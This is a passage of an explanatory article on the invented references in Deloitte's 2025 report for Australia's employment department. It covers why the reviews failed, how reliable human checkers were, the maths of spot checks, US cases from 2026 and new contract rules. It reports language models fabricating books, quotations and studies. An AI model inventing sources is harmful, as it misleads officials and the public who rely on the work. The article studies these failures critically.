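Deloitte's replacement references raise doubts about how much the report had relied on its sources. The original cited one of the invented Crawford books six times, with page ranges such as 47–9 and 112–15. Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same book chapter, by Crawford and two colleagues, and gave no page numbers. When a cited work never existed, there may also be no correct reference to restore. For the other invented book, Deloitte substituted a volume Crawford had co-edited, but a department official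 who checked the references thought a different book was intended.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also objected to how Deloitte had explained the errors. In a letter of 8 September, which the department released, deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations but had never told the department that AI had caused them. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that it had disclosed this. Rishniw asked Deloitte to correct that statement and to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

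Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September, and the department published it on 3 October. The new version removed the invented quotation and disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a service that provides OpenAI's models. But Deloitte said in its covering letter that this disclosure covered the agreed tool for technical work, and did not mention adding a similar note about the tools it had blamed for the errors. So a reader could learn that Deloitte had used AI without learning which parts of the text needed checking.

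Deloitte refunded about 22% of the fee. Finance officials confirmed the amount to the Senate in October and said they had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Greens Senator Barbara Pocock wanted Deloitte to repay the full fee. The department considered the report's substance intact and its recommendations unchanged.

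On the web page for the version dated 26 September, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

### Why the reviews before publication failed

Deloitte gave two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In its September letter, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some but not all of the errors. In an apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Under either explanation, nobody checked every finished reference against its source.

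Timing probably contributed. The AI tools altered the text at the end of the project, so checks of earlier drafts would not have covered the final footnotes. A coding agent's tests have the same limit, since they cover only the version of the code they were run on.

The department also had a chance to catch the errors. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 "initial formatting issues", nine of which concerned broken links in the footnotes, including three that led to a "page not found" error. The official had evidently clicked on links, but the references to the invented works had none, as is often the case for books and journal articles.

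Several people handled the report, and each could reasonably assume that someone else had checked its sources. Deloitte's writers could rely on the firm's reviewers, and the department could rely on a firm it was paying for expert assurance. An official tidying footnotes had no particular reason to doubt that a law professor had written a book the report cited. Nobody had the specific job of proving the report wrong, whereas Avianca's lawyers in *Mata* had a client who would benefit if the other side's cases were fake.

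Deloitte had also trained its team to check AI output against source materials, but the training wasn't enough on its own. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted by CFO Dive, advises firms to review AI output as if an intern or new employee had prepared it. This is sensible, but the manager also needs to ask for a copy of each source, because a manager who trusts an intern's footnotes would miss the same errors.

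### How well people check references

After the newspaper's questions, the department checked each reference and recorded a verdict, a note and usually a link. In its table for the final report, the checker marked 46 of the 140 entries as needing review. For 23 of these, the checker noted that they could not find the source or that it did not exist. Most of the other flags were for smaller faults, such as a misspelt name, a wrong year or an outdated version.

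Some of the 23 may have been obscure documents that were poorly described, rather than inventions. But others seem to combine real details. The report cited three times a speech supposedly given in September 2014 by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". The checker found a Justice Perry, a Dr Natalie Cujes, and a forum that met in July and November that year but not in September.

The table also shows that a careful human check can be unreliable. The report cited one ombudsman's report five times as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. The checker caught the error three times and marked the citation as accurate twice. Across Deloitte's two documents, the department also accepted as accurate citations that placed the same article by Carney in two different journals. One entry that passed had a web address ending in a string of repeated site names and "+2", which resembles the source labels in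 ChatGPT's search answers.

These few entries come from one exercise, so they don't give a general error rate for human reviewers. Looking up references was the department staff's whole task, so they still did much better than the peer reviewers of scientific papers, who let most missing references through.

Sorting the references by title would have made some of these mistakes easier to see, because the five ombudsman citations would have been next to each other. A checker would also have had to confirm only once that each work exists. If Deloitte's source list was accurate, simple software could have flagged every title in the finished footnotes that was not on the list.

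A second reviewer helps if both people check carefully. If each independently catches 60% of the errors, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first misses, and together they find 84%. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 35%, the pair finds about 58%, slightly less than one careful person would. An organisation could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting a few false references in a draft, much as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson did when they tested GPT-5 on legal briefs.

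### What a spot check can find

A busy official may prefer to check a sample of references. If a share p of the references is false and the official checks n of them at random, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of finding at least one false reference is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one reference in ten is false, the chance that ten checks find no false reference is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the official finds at least one 65% of the time. The table gives results for a long list.

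| Share of references that are false | Chance of finding one in 10 checks | In 20 checks | In 30 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 299 |

Spot checks work well on a report with many invented sources. Deloitte's report had 140 entries, and the department could not find 23 of them. If an official had checked ten entries at random, the chance of including at least one of those 23 would have been about 84%. Doing this before publication would probably have prevented the affair, provided the official had treated a missing source as a warning and not as another formatting issue.

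The sample of references has to be random. The first 15 entries in the department's table all led to real sources, but the source for the sixteenth was missing, so someone who checked only the first 15 would have found nothing seriously wrong. Checking only references with links would also have failed, because none of the 23 had a link.

An official who checks ten random references and finds them all sound can be fairly confident that most of the list is sound, but can't conclude that all of it is. If 26% of a report's references were false, ten random checks would still all come up clean about 5% of the time.

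Checking a small sample of references is unlikely to catch a rare error. If one reference in a list of 100 is false, an official who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the official has to check 95, and at that point it makes more sense to check all 100.

Checking a sample of ten references in Deloitte's report would have found one or two of the 23 missing sources on average and left more than 20 in place. If a sample turns up an invented source, someone therefore has to check every reference. They should also check every reference from the start when a single false source could do serious damage, as a false quotation from a judge could in a report on whether the government is obeying the law.

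Looking up every source shows only that the sources exist. The newspaper also questioned whether Carney's article supported the recommendation that cited it. Deloitte called the apparent conflict "largely academic in nature" and defended its reading. To settle the disagreement, someone has to compare the article with the recommendation.

### Cases from the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued new funding notices for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required funded organisations to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works, and cited seven publications in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes the resulting lawsuit by two counties and two non-profit groups. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked up every citation. Two cited articles did not exist.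 Three other citations named real authors but the wrong journals, and the similar articles those authors had written did not support the department's claims. One of these articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners.

Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in August that citing studies that seem not to exist, or not to support the claim, is "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not establish which tool, if any, the department had used, though a citation to a non-existent study is no better if a person invented it.

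The law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous studies have shown to work. The department acknowledged in its notice a "near absence" of teaching standards for body literacy, so there was probably little research to cite. Crosscheck notes that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence. As in *Mata*, a language model asked for support can invent it. Officials who can't find support for a policy themselves have particular reason to doubt any that a chatbot quickly supplies.

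Unlike the Australian report, the funding notices had opponents with a strong reason to check them. The false citations reached a judge within about two months, but most government documents are never challenged in court.

In a second US case, an appeals board found signs that a government contractor had used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*). If it did, the false content was deliberate, so neither asking the contractor to review its AI output nor checking a library catalogue would help. The agency would have to compare the documents with records that the contractor doesn't control, such as a bank's.

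### What governments now require of contractors

Australia has changed its contracts since the Deloitte affair. The government's plan for AI in the public service set the end of 2025 as the target for requiring suppliers on two large consultancy panels to declare any planned use of AI, according to the Australian Government's *Appendix A*. Deloitte had won its contract through one of these panels. Under the new terms, described in an email released by the Department of Finance, an agency either refuses to let the supplier use AI or consents after learning which systems the supplier will use, how, and to what extent.

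| Question | New terms for the two panels | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs? | An agency officer and a representative of the supplier sign the work order | Whether anyone certifies that the sources exist |
| What must the supplier check? | The output of any AI system, through "quality assurance checks" | Whether this means opening every source |
| What record must it keep? | Detailed records of how it used AI | Whether these include evidence for each reference |
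| Who pays for errors? | The supplier remains responsible for its work under separate clauses | How much it must repay |

The duty to check output is an improvement, but it might not have prevented the errors in 2025. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output, and a firm could make the same claim under a vague requirement. A stronger clause would require the supplier to list, for each reference, who opened the source, when, and which passage supports the claim. The department's own table is close to such a list. Florida's new rule for court filings has a similar advantage because it requires verification whether or not the filer used AI.

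The consent rule addresses part of what went wrong, because the department had approved AI for analysing code but did not know it was also used on the citations. The rule also covers unplanned uses, such as tidying footnotes with a chatbot, though it only helps if the person doing so remembers the contract.

The Oberon Review reports that the government also planned a clause making consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used". Such a clause needs consequences behind it, and the existing ones depend heavily on agencies' decisions. Under a code of conduct in force since July 2024, agencies can exclude a supplier from a tender, demand improvements or cancel a contract. Procurement rules from November 2025 also require officials to consider a supplier's ethical conduct, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). In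 December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers.

Official records may not capture cases like this one. The Department of Finance noted in early 2026 that three reports to the Senate on large consultancy contracts recorded no breaches of the code. Those reports cover only contracts worth at least A$2 million, more than four times the price of Deloitte's review.

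Contracts also require suppliers to notify the government of significant events, such as matters that could damage its reputation. Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance only after the newspaper published its story, and argued that the errors had no material adverse effect. Suppliers' reports of their own mistakes are useful, but a government that relies on them will tend to hear about errors that someone else has already found.

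Other countries have concentrated on disclosure. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* tells buyers they "may wish to" make suppliers declare AI they use to deliver a service. In the United States, the agency that runs much of federal purchasing drafted a clause in early 2026 that would give contractors 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system they use, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Disclosure that early could miss a tool that staff start using at the end of a project, as Deloitte's staff did.

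### Whether full checking costs too much

The obvious objection to checking everything is that it uses up the time AI saves. Governments produce vast numbers of documents, and in most of them a wrong footnote couldn't hurt anyone. A rule that applied equally to a lunch invitation and a legal audit would waste money, and staff would soon learn to mark documents as checked without checking them.

For a major report, though, the cost is small. If looking up a reference takes five minutes, checking all 140 entries in Deloitte's report would take less than 12 hours. At A$300 an hour, that is A$3,500, or 0.8% of the fee. If reading the relevant passage to see whether it supports the claim takes half an hour per reference, that comes to 70 hours and A$21,000, about 5% of the fee and less than a quarter of what Deloitte repaid. The times and hourly rate are guesses, but they would have to be far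 too low to change the conclusion.

The comparison also leaves out the work of department staff, who had to check the references themselves, deal with the press and publish the report three times. Under the contract, the supplier could have checked the references once, before delivery, and included that work in the price.

The amount of checking should therefore depend on how much harm a false statement could cause. For an internal briefing that nobody will act on directly, checking a random sample of ten references is probably enough. If any of them can't be found, all the references should be looked up. For a report that affects people's welfare payments, someone other than the writer should open every source after the last edit and read the passages behind each legal claim and main recommendation.
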